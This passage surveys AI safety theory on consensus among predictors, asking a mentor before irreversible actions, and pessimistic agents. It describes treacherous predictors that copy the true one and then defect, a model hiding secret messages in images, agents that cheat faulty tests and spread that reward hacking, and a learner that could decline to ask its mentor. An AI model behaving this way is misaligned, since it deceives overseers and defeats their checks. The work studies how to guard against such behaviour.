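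One false belief can also make the answer to a much broader question wrong. In Christiano's example, a user asks whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, the user asks the same question about each half of the range and rewards the system if the answers are consistent. The user then picks one half at random, splits it again, and continues down to a single number, which is easy to check by hand. If the system believes that 1 is prime and is right about every other number, its answer about the full range is wrong but consistent with its other answers. The user discovers the error only when the random path ends at 1, which happens once in 8,000 attempts. Christiano concludes that people need a way to direct their checks toward the answers most likely to surprise them.

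### One human answer a day

*Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* turns this into an open mathematical problem. In it, a system answers 100,000 questions each day by predicting what a human would say, and the human has time to answer one of them. If even one prediction is unacceptable, the day goes badly.

The system is a strong learner, in that its total log loss over any sequence of questions the human answers is at most 10 bits more than some good predictor's. (Log loss in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer, so a probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 1 bit.) A day can go badly only if the system's expected loss over all 100,000 questions is at least 1 bit more than the good predictor's.

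If the human answers a random question each day, the system loses an average of only 1/100,000 of a bit per bad day. It can lose 10 bits in total, so there may be 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days.

The user can do much better if the system is an explicit mixture of hypotheses and competent ones make up at least 1/1,000 of it. In the simplest case, there are 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, one of which is always right. On any bad day, some hypothesis disagrees with the right one about some question. Each time a human answers a question on which the hypotheses disagree, the answer rules out at least one wrong hypothesis, so there are at most 999 bad days. Christiano doubts that any strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000, since each wrong hypothesis might err on a different question.

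A neural network produces a single prediction, and the user can't see which hypotheses about the human it is combining, so can't compare them. The user could ask the network to suggest questions it would answer badly, but a question isn't useful just because the network does badly on it. If the human has to name any number from 1 to 1,000, even an excellent predictor will do poorly and learn almost nothing from the answer. A question is useful when the network does worse on it than a good predictor would, but the user has no good predictor to compare it with. Christiano knew of no method that finds such questions in the worst case, and thought the problem might be impossible without further assumptions.

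He was especially interested in a harder version, in which each question can lead to others, as in the prime example. If every string of up to 100 bits has its own question, there are about 2^101 possible questions a day, so a bound proportional to the number of questions is too large to be useful.

### Answering only when every predictor agrees

Searching for contentious questions has a danger of its own. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, by the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, points out that a malicious predictor could deliberately disagree about a strange question that would do harm when the human read it. Taylor's scheme asks the human only questions that have come up anyway:

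1. Take the next question and collect an answer from every predictor that has done well so far.
2. If they agree, give that answer.
3. If they disagree, ask the human, use the human's answer, and score the predictors against it.

A malicious predictor can wait for a convenient question, but it can't write one.

The scheme resembles "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced this framework for situations where a learner's choices affect what it sees next. An adversary chooses the questions. The learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct answer. One inaccurate answer counts as complete failure, and the learner may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

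Suppose there are four predictors. A always gives the human's answer, but the user doesn't know this.

| Question | A | B | C | D | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | The system answers yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no | The human says no, and C drops out |
| 3 | no | yes | – | no | The human says no, and B drops out |
| 4 | yes | – | – | yes | The system answers yes |
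| 5 | yes | – | – | no | The human says yes, and D drops out |

From question 6 onward, the system gives A's answers. It has made three queries and no mistakes.

The system queries the human only when two remaining predictors disagree. They can't both match the human, so each query eliminates at least one predictor, and never the good one. With *N* predictors, the system therefore makes **at most *N* − 1 queries**. Every answer it gives without asking is correct, because the good predictor agreed with it. This holds even if the bad predictors outnumber the good one and coordinate perfectly. Unlike Hedge, the system doesn't have to make mistakes to learn which predictors are bad.

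The predictors can be hypotheses about a situation, and there may be far fewer hypotheses than possible questions. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 patrons there are over a million possible groups, but only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles. The owner therefore needs at most 379 queries to learn to predict every fight.

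A learner that may occasionally be wrong needs far fewer queries. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies the range between KWIK, which allows no mistakes, and learners that must always answer. With 1,000 predictors and yes-or-no questions, KWIK may take 999 queries, while the Halving Algorithm, which always follows the majority, makes no queries and at most nine mistakes. A learner allowed one mistake needs at most 43 queries, provided it finds out when it has made the mistake. It follows the majority when the dissenters are few enough to sort through later if they turn out to be right. Otherwise it asks, and either answer rules out many predictors. Needing fewer queries doesn't help, however, if the one mistake is irreversible.

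Some rules take a great many queries to learn without mistakes. Suppose an action is permitted only if it meets every condition on a hidden list, drawn from 40 possible conditions. A learner that guesses "not permitted" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes. Li and colleagues show that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^20 queries, or about a million, because each answer of "not permitted" rules out so few lists. *Reliable prediction* notes that KWIK guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of predictors or a class of linear ones.

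Noise in the human's answers increases the number of queries needed. If the answer is a probability and the human's responses vary, Li and colleagues' formula requires 185 observations to estimate a single probability to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, and about 18,400 to estimate it to within 0.01.

Each bad predictor can also time its one disagreement, perhaps for a moment when the system can't wait for a person. Taylor suggests predicting which questions will come up and asking a person the contentious ones early. The search for these questions should be weak and shouldn't look inside the predictors, so that they can't use it to show the human carefully designed questions.

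The guarantee concerns agreement with the human, who may be wrong. If a predictor gives a correct answer and the human gives an incorrect one, the predictor is scored as wrong. The rule therefore suits predictors of what a person would say or approve, but it can't identify predictors whose judgment is better than the human's.

Christiano's *Delegating to a mixed crowd* sketches a way for the human to judge harder questions. Ten agents, of which perhaps only one or two are helpful, propose actions and challenge one another's proposals. They bet points on what the human would conclude after hearing the argument, and the human looks mainly at claims where the bets differ. Christiano guesses that this would work only if the arguments themselves worked.

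### Imitating a human who doesn't always choose the same way

A person who approves a request today might refuse a similar one tomorrow, so a single answer can't eliminate a hypothesis about how that person decides. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, extend the consensus rule to this case. Their imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about a human demonstrator, each with a prior probability. The list can be infinite, but it must contain the true hypothesis. At each step the imitator does the following:

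1. It updates the hypotheses by Bayes' rule, using only the actions the human chose.
2. It ranks them by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
4. With the probability left over, it asks the human to choose.

Suppose the human approves a request with probability 0.9 under one kept hypothesis and 0.6 under the other. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so it approves with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.1, and asks the human the remaining 30 per cent of the time. If the first hypothesis is true, the human would refuse 10 per cent of the time. With the imitator, the total chance of refusal is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 13 per cent.

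As long as the true hypothesis is among those kept, the imitator can't make any action much more likely than the human would. If it asks with probability *q*, the action is at most 1 + *q* times as likely as under the human. An action the human would never take has no chance of happening. These small increases can compound over many steps, so Cohen and colleagues also need to show that queries become rare. If *w* is the prior probability of the true hypothesis, |A| is the number of actions and qₜ is the probability of asking at step *t*, then

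E[Σₜ qₜ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

The true hypothesis stays in the set of kept hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The bound on the sum of qₜ³ doesn't limit the total number of queries. If the query probability qₜ falls like 1/√t, for example, the imitator asks about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 times in the first million, and never stops asking.

The main theorem limits the probability of any bad event under the imitator in terms of its probability under the human. It assumes that the environment never resets, and it applies however bad the event is, so it covers traps, which most regret bounds do not. However, the imitator inherits the human's limits, and guarantees for an agent meant to do better than its mentor require stronger assumptions.

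The bounds in these theorems are far too large to be useful in practice. Suppose there are 100 equally likely hypotheses and two actions, and α = 0.0001, which keeps the true hypothesis under consideration with probability 99 per cent. The bound on the sum of cubes is then about 5 × 10¹⁵, whereas a noiseless consensus rule would need at most 99 queries. After 1,000 steps, the theorem about bad events limits only events whose probability, if the human were acting, has millions of zeros after the decimal point.

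Cohen and colleagues' simulation did much better than the theorems guarantee. Their imitator learned to recommend restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the human an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client quit. However, the imitator's hypotheses included the true one, and none were designed to deceive. Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses of their results are the need to include the true hypothesis and the need to choose α well without knowing *w*.

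### Hypotheses that copy the true one

A hypothesis can match the human perfectly until a false prediction would do the most damage. Christiano raised this problem in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the result. He imagined *N* hypotheses, one of them true, and *N* decisions. On one decision, all the false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis gives the wrong answer. One hypothesis disagrees with all the rest on every decision, so the system can't distinguish the catastrophic decision from the others and has to ask the human every time.

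The number of queries therefore grows like 1/*w*. Christiano guessed that *w* is below 2^(−10^14) for a full description of a human. Cohen replied that ordinary observations would quickly eliminate most of the wrong hypotheses. The number of queries would then depend on how probable the treacherous hypotheses are compared with the true one.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm with that property for a human who always answers the same way. It assumes a known upper limit on the total prior probability of malicious hypotheses. For yes-or-no questions, the system answers if one side leads by more than this limit, since malicious hypotheses can't account for the whole lead. It also answers if no remaining hypothesis supports the other side. Otherwise, it asks the human. It makes on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries, where ε is the limit and the true hypothesis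 has a prior probability of at least δ. If ε is 1 per cent and δ is 0.01 per cent, that is roughly 100 queries, compared with up to about 10,000 for the plain consensus rule.

Christiano accepted the algorithm but thought ε/δ might be 2^100 or more. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, he argued, it wouldn't be surprising for the honest one to need 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Cohen expected the treacherous model to be longer, because it must compute both the right answer and when to depart from it. Christiano objected that a program can be shorter than its parts. A short program can generate a long description of a human and then run it, while an honest model might have to contain the whole description. Neither could estimate the ratio, which determines the resources the algorithm needs.

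Treacherous hypotheses might also cooperate. Evan Hubinger suggested that they could all copy the true hypothesis until it was no longer among those kept, and then defect together. Cohen answered that this can't happen if α is low enough. A hypothesis gains on the true one only by predicting the human better, and a perfect copy predicts equally well.

Even with a favorable ratio, the system would have to run many hypotheses at every step, but efficient training methods usually produce a single model. Christiano also worried that many safe systems might stop to wait for a human at the same time.

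### Using several trained models instead

Developers who can't run a Bayesian mixture could compare models that already exist. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, do this for open-ended outputs such as code and images, where two models almost never produce exactly the same thing. Their algorithm draws an output from one of *k* models at random and works out how likely each model was to produce it. It accepts the output with probability

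(average of the *s* lowest probabilities) ÷ (average of all *k* probabilities),

where *s* is the number of models that the user believes to be safe. After *R* rejections it abstains, and a user could then turn to a human.

With three models and *s* = 2, an output has an 83 per cent chance of acceptance if the models give it probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. A malicious model might hide a secret message in an image that looks normal. If it gives that image a probability of 0.9 and the other two each give it 0.001, the image has a 0.3 per cent chance of acceptance. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average risk of the safest *s* models, and nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance. If *s* = 1 and *R* = 1, each output gets the lowest probability that any model gives it, as in Cohen and colleagues' rule.

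The drawback is that the algorithm may abstain often. How often depends on how much the models overlap, which is measured by averaging the *s* lowest probabilities for each possible output and adding up these averages. With *R* = 10, the algorithm abstains 0.1 per cent of the time if the sum is 0.5, and 90 per cent of the time if it is 0.01. Even harmless language models may overlap very little. If only one model is safe, the others can force the algorithm to abstain by giving every safe output a probability of zero.

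### Models that make the same mistakes

A consensus rule fails when every model gives the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

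Using models from several developers may help only a little. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after controlling for accuracy and other features. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. The average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83 across questions, or about 0.65 when extreme questions counted for less. Epidemic forecasting has a similar problem. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that combining Covid-19 models reduced error by 34 per cent relative to a simple baseline, while unbiased models with independent errors could have reduced it by 97 per cent.

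Consensus can still do much better than voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. But at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so a system that answered only when all 15 agreed would have been wrong on at most 1.6 per cent. The theorem, however, requires one model that is always right, and the best one here was wrong on almost a tenth of the questions. A rule that dropped each model after its first error would soon have none left.

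A model can also stop being good because of what it sees the others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only code that cheated the test could pass. The instructions forbade this and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Working alone, 7 per cent of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

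Four agents that each cheated independently 7 per cent of the time would all cheat on about one problem in 42,000. At 94 per cent, they would all cheat on 78 per cent of problems. When all four cheated, a system that compared their programs' results on the faulty test would find agreement and not ask a human.

Human feedback might not stop cheating from spreading if the other agents can see the rejected work. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

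These results are a reason to keep predictors apart and start each one afresh for every question. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70 per cent of new problems within the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Agents that had started with an empty record cheated on 32 per cent. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate fell from 70 to 39 per cent. The experiments cover only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

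One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. One such model in the group would be enough to trigger a query, even if the user didn't know which one it was. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A user therefore can't assume that a particular developer's models will dissent.

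## Asking for help before an irreversible action

An imitator avoids traps about as well as the human it copies. A learner meant to outperform the human has to take actions the human wouldn't, and it may discover only afterward that one of them was a permanent mistake.

### Two identical doors

Suppose a learner with 10,000 days faces two identical doors. One leads to a room that pays 1 unit a day, and the other leads to a room that pays nothing. The learner can only find out which is which by opening a door, and neither room has an exit. If it opens the left door with probability *p*, its expected regret is 10,000(1 − *p*) when the left door is the good one and 10,000*p* when the right door is. At least one of these is 5,000 or more, which is half the number of days, so no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than time.

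Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar example and describes how most learning theory avoids the problem. Some theorems assume that there are no traps. Others assume that the learner returns to the start after each episode or, like ordinary regret, count only the losses it could still have avoided from its current state. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such settings eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. If one of two buttons causes permanent ruin and a learner presses a random button on 1 per cent of days, its chance of avoiding ruin for 1,000 days is less than 1 per cent.

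The learner therefore needs knowledge that it can't get by trial and error, and in most of the theorems below a trusted mentor provides it. The learner decides whether to act alone or defer to the mentor. This reverses the usual direction of deference, because the learner may be more capable than the mentor. The results still matter to anyone who lets such a system act, because that person relies on it to ask for help at the right moments.

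### Delegative reinforcement learning

In Kosoy's protocol, the learner either acts or delegates in each round. If it delegates, the mentor chooses an action, which affects the world just as if the learner had taken it, and the learner sees both the action and the result. Kosoy makes two assumptions about the mentor:

- The mentor never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
- In every situation, the mentor takes a best long-term action with at least some small probability ε.

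The learner starts with *N* equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes both how the world responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. At the start of each short interval, pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, and follow the plan that would be best if it were true.
2. Before each action, check the remaining hypotheses. If they all imply that the mentor would sometimes take this action here, it is safe, so take it. If any implies that the mentor never would, delegate.
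3. Update the probabilities using what happened, including anything the mentor did.
4. Drop any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

In a discussion of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the proposal, Kosoy describes a world with three actions. One leads to a trap, one does nothing and one gives a reward of 1. Suppose these are three unlabelled buttons, and the mentor never presses the trap but presses the other two equally often. The learner starts with six hypotheses, one for each way to assign the actions to the buttons. Any button could be the trap, so the learner delegates. If the mentor presses the button that does nothing, two hypotheses remain, and either of the other buttons could still be the trap, so the learner delegates again. Once the mentor presses the button that gives the reward, the learner presses it from then on. This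 takes two delegations on average. The mentor alone would average a reward of one half per round, so the learner ends up doing almost twice as well as the mentor.

Delegation becomes rare because the learner gains information each time it delegates. It typically delegates when one hypothesis assigns a probability above ε to the mentor taking an action and another assigns zero. Watching the mentor helps the learner tell the two hypotheses apart. The learner starts with limited uncertainty, ln *N*, so it can't keep gaining this much information forever.

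The learner drops unlikely hypotheses because otherwise a single far-fetched one could make it delegate indefinitely. This lets it take calculated risks, but there is a small chance that it drops the true hypothesis and then enters a trap.

Kosoy measures time by a horizon, beyond which the learner gives little weight to rewards. Regret is of order horizon^(3/4), and the number of delegations is of order horizon^(1/4). If the constants are 1, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of about 1,000, or 0.1 per step, and about 10 delegations. A horizon of 100 million steps gives a regret of 0.01 per step and about 100 delegations.

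The constants are large, however. They grow roughly like *N*^(3/2) and also depend on ε and the number of actions. With 10 hypotheses, two actions and a mentor who takes the best action at least 10 per cent of the time, Kosoy's formula multiplies the regret by at least 72. At a horizon of 10,000 steps, the bound then exceeds the most the learner could lose. Guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 would take a horizon of about 280 billion steps. The figure of 10 delegations rises to about 3,800.

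### Average risk and total risk

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. In each round the learner sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ is the chance of getting through round *t* without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving all *T* rounds is therefore the product

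μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the learner's. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in reality we see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so it learns only by watching the mentor.

A product is a much stricter objective than a sum. The table gives the chance of surviving every round when the risk per round depends on the length of the game:

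| Risk per round | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 0.003% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1/T | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1/T^1.5 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

The average risk falls toward zero in every row, but the total risk falls only in the last. The first row corresponds to an ordinary regret bound of order √T, such as Hedge's, so a learner that satisfies such a bound could still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues want the learner's total risk beyond the mentor's to approach zero as the game gets longer, while the learner asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

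### When occasional questions aren't enough

In general, if the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor for help shrinks to zero, the learner's worst-case regret approaches 1. This means the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid. The result holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner knows them all in advance.

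The proof divides the range of inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk, and the other carries a small risk that is greatest in the middle. A query in one section gives the learner no information about the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, and the risk in the middle of a section is 1 in 20,000. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, and the learner guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore makes about 450,000 mistakes, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

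To avoid this result, Plaut and colleagues need two assumptions. One is local generalization, which means that the mentor's action for one input is almost as good for a similar input. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input *x*, then

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant *L*. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably safe for a similar spot of 3.1 mm. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the description of the input has to represent the two spots as dissimilar. The learner needn't know *L*, but it must be able to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones.

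The other assumption is that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. This is always true for a finite class, but for an infinite class it depends on how the inputs arise, because an adversary can make even a simple rule hard to learn. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) gives an example in which the right label changes at a hidden boundary. The adversary always asks about the midpoint of the range where the boundary could still be. Earlier answers therefore never determine the next label, so the learner must either guess or accept a penalty for asking an expert, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

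But after 20 such questions, that range is only about a millionth of its original width. With local generalization, a wrong guess so close to the boundary adds very little risk. Plaut and colleagues show that their problem can be solved for at least some classes that an adversary makes unlearnable in the ordinary setting.

The algorithm limits the number of mistakes by running Hedge on the candidate rules. It updates the weights only when it queries the mentor, which it does at random in a small share of rounds. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also checks the action that Hedge recommends before taking it, by looking for an earlier query in which the mentor took the same action on a very similar input. If it finds none, it asks the mentor.

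Suppose a single feature describes each input, there are a million rounds, and *L* is 1. The learner then makes about 100 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. It relies on earlier answers only within a distance of 0.0001, so each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, and the total is about 0.01. In a longer game the learner would choose a smaller distance, so the total risk can fall as the number of rounds grows.

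The guarantee weakens quickly as inputs become more complicated:

| Features per input | Added risk over a million rounds | Share of rounds with a query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

The bound on risk also contains a logarithm that would multiply the middle column by about 14. Even without it, bringing the added risk down to 0.01 with ten features would take about 10⁴² rounds. The learner's queries have to cover the whole space of situations, and the number of small regions in that space grows exponentially with the number of features.

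### Earning rewards as well as staying safe

A learner can avoid most catastrophes by copying the mentor closely, but people usually also want it to accomplish something. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to rewards. Their measure, a form of policy regret, compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

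The algorithm keeps the same structure and needs no change to earn rewards. Suppose its mistakes create a total chance of 2 per cent that it ends up somewhere the mentor wouldn't have gone. On any given day, the chance that those mistakes have put it in a worse place is then at most 2 per cent. Over 10,000 days with rewards between 0 and 1, it loses at most 200 units of reward from being in worse places. In general, multiplying a bound on the total risk by roughly the number of days gives a bound on lost reward, so the average loss per day shrinks as the total risk does.

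For one feature and constants of 1, the bounds for 10,000 steps are about 1,000 units of regret and 1,000 queries. For ten features, both rise to about 6,600. Kosoy's rates give the same 1,000 units of regret with only 10 delegations, but they assume a short list of hypotheses and a finite number of possible situations. The 2025 theorem allows infinitely many situations, so the learner may never see the same one twice. But it only guarantees that the learner does nearly as well as the mentor, while Kosoy's learner can approach the best possible reward.

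Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use because representing the class of rules takes too much computation and the learner must measure similarity perfectly. This means always knowing when a situation is unfamiliar, which remains a major open problem in machine learning. They suggest that an initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number of queries.

### Abstaining when there is no mentor

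There may be too many AI systems for each to have a human mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies what a learner can do if its only safe option is to do nothing. In each round, the learner either abstains, which always gives a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but could be negative by any amount. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar.

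A learner that always tries the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. But caution doesn't always work either. Suppose that all 10,000 inputs are equally unfamiliar, and that the policy earns either 1 on every input or −9,999 on every input. As with the two doors, either choice could turn out badly. Trying the policy once could lose 9,999 units, while doing nothing every time could forgo 10,000.

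Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm experiments only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs. It divides the region into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the evidence shows that the policy is harmful there. Outside the region, it always abstains. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, or about 9 for 10,000 rounds. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a single mistake in the region loses at most about 9 units of reward, which later rounds can make up.

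With one feature, the algorithm's regret bound after T rounds grows like T^(2/3) × (ln T)², plus the number of inputs that fall outside the region. With constants of 1, the first term alone is about 39,000 after 10,000 rounds, while a learner that always abstained would lose at most 10,000. The algorithm's bound becomes the lower of the two only after about 25 million rounds. The bound also assumes that inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, so it isn't a worst-case guarantee.

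Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no mistake in their model is strictly permanent, since a long enough game can make up for any finite loss. In a real trap, no amount of time can make up for the loss. Doing nothing may also be unsafe, for example when a robot is halfway through an operation.

### When the mentor is slow, mistaken or manipulated

Retraining can tolerate some delay when stakes are low, but here the mentor has to answer before the learner acts. In the example with one feature and a million rounds, the learner makes about 100,000 queries. A person answering one a minute, eight hours a day, would need 208 working days. The theorems don't cover cases where the learner can't safely wait and must act without an answer.

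Plaut, Zhu and Russell allow the mentor to make mistakes, but they guarantee only that the learner will be almost as safe as the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one, and a learner that matches this has zero regret. They say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications that have no such mentor.

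Kosoy's guarantee requires a mentor who never enters a trap. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy describes starting with strong assumptions about the user and then relaxing them. The earlier version assumes that the user's most likely action is the best one. Delegative reinforcement learning drops this assumption, and a later proposal assumes even less.

A learner could also treat the mentor's answer as evidence instead of an instruction. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) proves a regret bound for a learner that incurs a penalty for each query to an expert and may then correct the expert's answer. The part of the bound that comes from using these answers depends on the number of queries, not the number of rounds. But the learner needs evidence of the expert's errors to learn when to overrule the expert, and if an error leads into a trap, this evidence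 comes too late for the learner to avoid the trap.

Manipulation is harder to handle, because the learner's own actions can make the mentor unreliable. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats this as another kind of trap. In a "corrupt" state, someone may have manipulated or replaced the mentor, or sabotaged the channel between the mentor and the learner. The learner can avoid these states by watching which actions the mentor avoids while the mentor is still reliable. This works only if the mentor is extremely averse to corruption and acts as if the learner would take the worst possible actions once corruption occurred. Kosoy calls the assumptions about the mentor unrealistically strong.

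All these theorems also assume that the learner runs the stated algorithm. Hedge protects a user from dishonest predictors because the user controls the weights. Here the learner decides when to ask, so an AI system with aims of its own could choose not to. A user could guard against this by letting the AI system only propose actions and running the similarity check in a separate, simple program. The program would block any action that the mentor hadn't taken in a very similar situation. Under local generalization, the limit on the harm from each mistake would still hold, whatever the system's aims.

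But the check alone isn't enough. A system that proposed a wrong but familiar action in every round could add 0.0001 to the risk each time, and over a million rounds a catastrophe would be almost certain. To keep such mistakes rare, the user would also need Hedge and a class of rules that includes the mentor's rule.

### Traps that only the stronger system understands

The hardest case for these methods is a trap that the mentor can't recognise. Kosoy notes in the earlier essay that prior knowledge limits any guarantee. No algorithm can guarantee good results if an action is a trap in one possible world and necessary in another, and nothing observable distinguishes the two beforehand. When the mentor is uncertain, Kosoy can prove only that the learner will eventually do about as well as possible given the mentor's beliefs. If the mentor is 90 per cent sure that the left door is the good one,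 and has no way to find out more, the learner should open it and accept a 10 per cent chance of the trap.

Kosoy's algorithm can make a more capable learner discard knowledge that its mentor lacks. Suppose that opening a valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently wrecking a plant, and that the learner is almost certain of this. The mentor doesn't know, and opens the valve once without harm. Every hypothesis includes the assumption that the mentor never risks a trap, so any hypothesis in which the valve is dangerous also implies that the mentor would never open it. The learner therefore rejects those hypotheses, even though they were right about the valve. If it then opens the valve 10,000 times, the plant's chance of surviving is about 1 in 22,000.

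The mentor may also have been safe only in familiar surroundings. Someone who runs an ordinary power station well might not know which actions are safe in a reactor that an AI system has half built. The system could explain its plan before starting, so that the mentor understands the situation before taking over. This helps only if the mentor can follow the explanation and the system has described the dangers honestly.

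## A pessimistic agent that returns control to a mentor

The learners that ask a mentor for help before acting need a short list of hypotheses or a reliable way to measure how similar two situations are. An agent in the open world may have neither. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that avoids new situations without needing a definition of "new". It acts to maximise reward most of the time, but gives control to a mentor when its forecast of future reward becomes very low. The agent is also meant to be safe when the reward is a flawed measure of what people want, since a capable agent might find harmful ways to earn a high score.

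### Why exploring agents must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are meant to succeed in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent must eventually do about as well as possible from whatever situation it has reached. This standard is lenient, because an agent stuck in a trap can meet it by doing about as well as the trap allows.

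Even so, the agent has to keep trying every computable course of action in every situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it presses a button 1,000 times, gains nothing and gives up for good. Some other environment is identical up to that point, but the 1,001st press brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that gave up would never find out, so it would not be optimal there. It therefore has to press again, and the same argument applies after every further press. If one of the courses of action it can try would destroy it, it will eventually be destroyed or lose the ability to try. The proof assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring.

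A Bayesian agent can avoid this outcome by deciding that exploration is no longer worthwhile. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of ½. Another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but has an even chance of never giving any reward. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that the action will never give a reward is 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. The agent may therefore never discover that the action has started to give rewards. Ebtekar and Cohen accept this caution and leave most exploration to mentors.

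### How the handcuffs work

The agent predicts with a Bayesian mixture, which is a weighted average of every environment that a program can generate. Each program gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any sequence of actions. Shorter programs start with more weight, and Bayes' rule shifts weight toward those that predict well. AIXI, an idealised design by Marcus Hutter, is an agent that maximises expected reward under this mixture.

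Ebtekar and Cohen make one change to AIXI's beliefs. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. As ordinary rewards come in, programs that predicted an early disaster lose their weight, while programs in which disaster follows some event that hasn't happened yet keep theirs. The agent therefore expects to keep doing well as long as nothing new happens, and believes it has much more to lose than to gain from a change.

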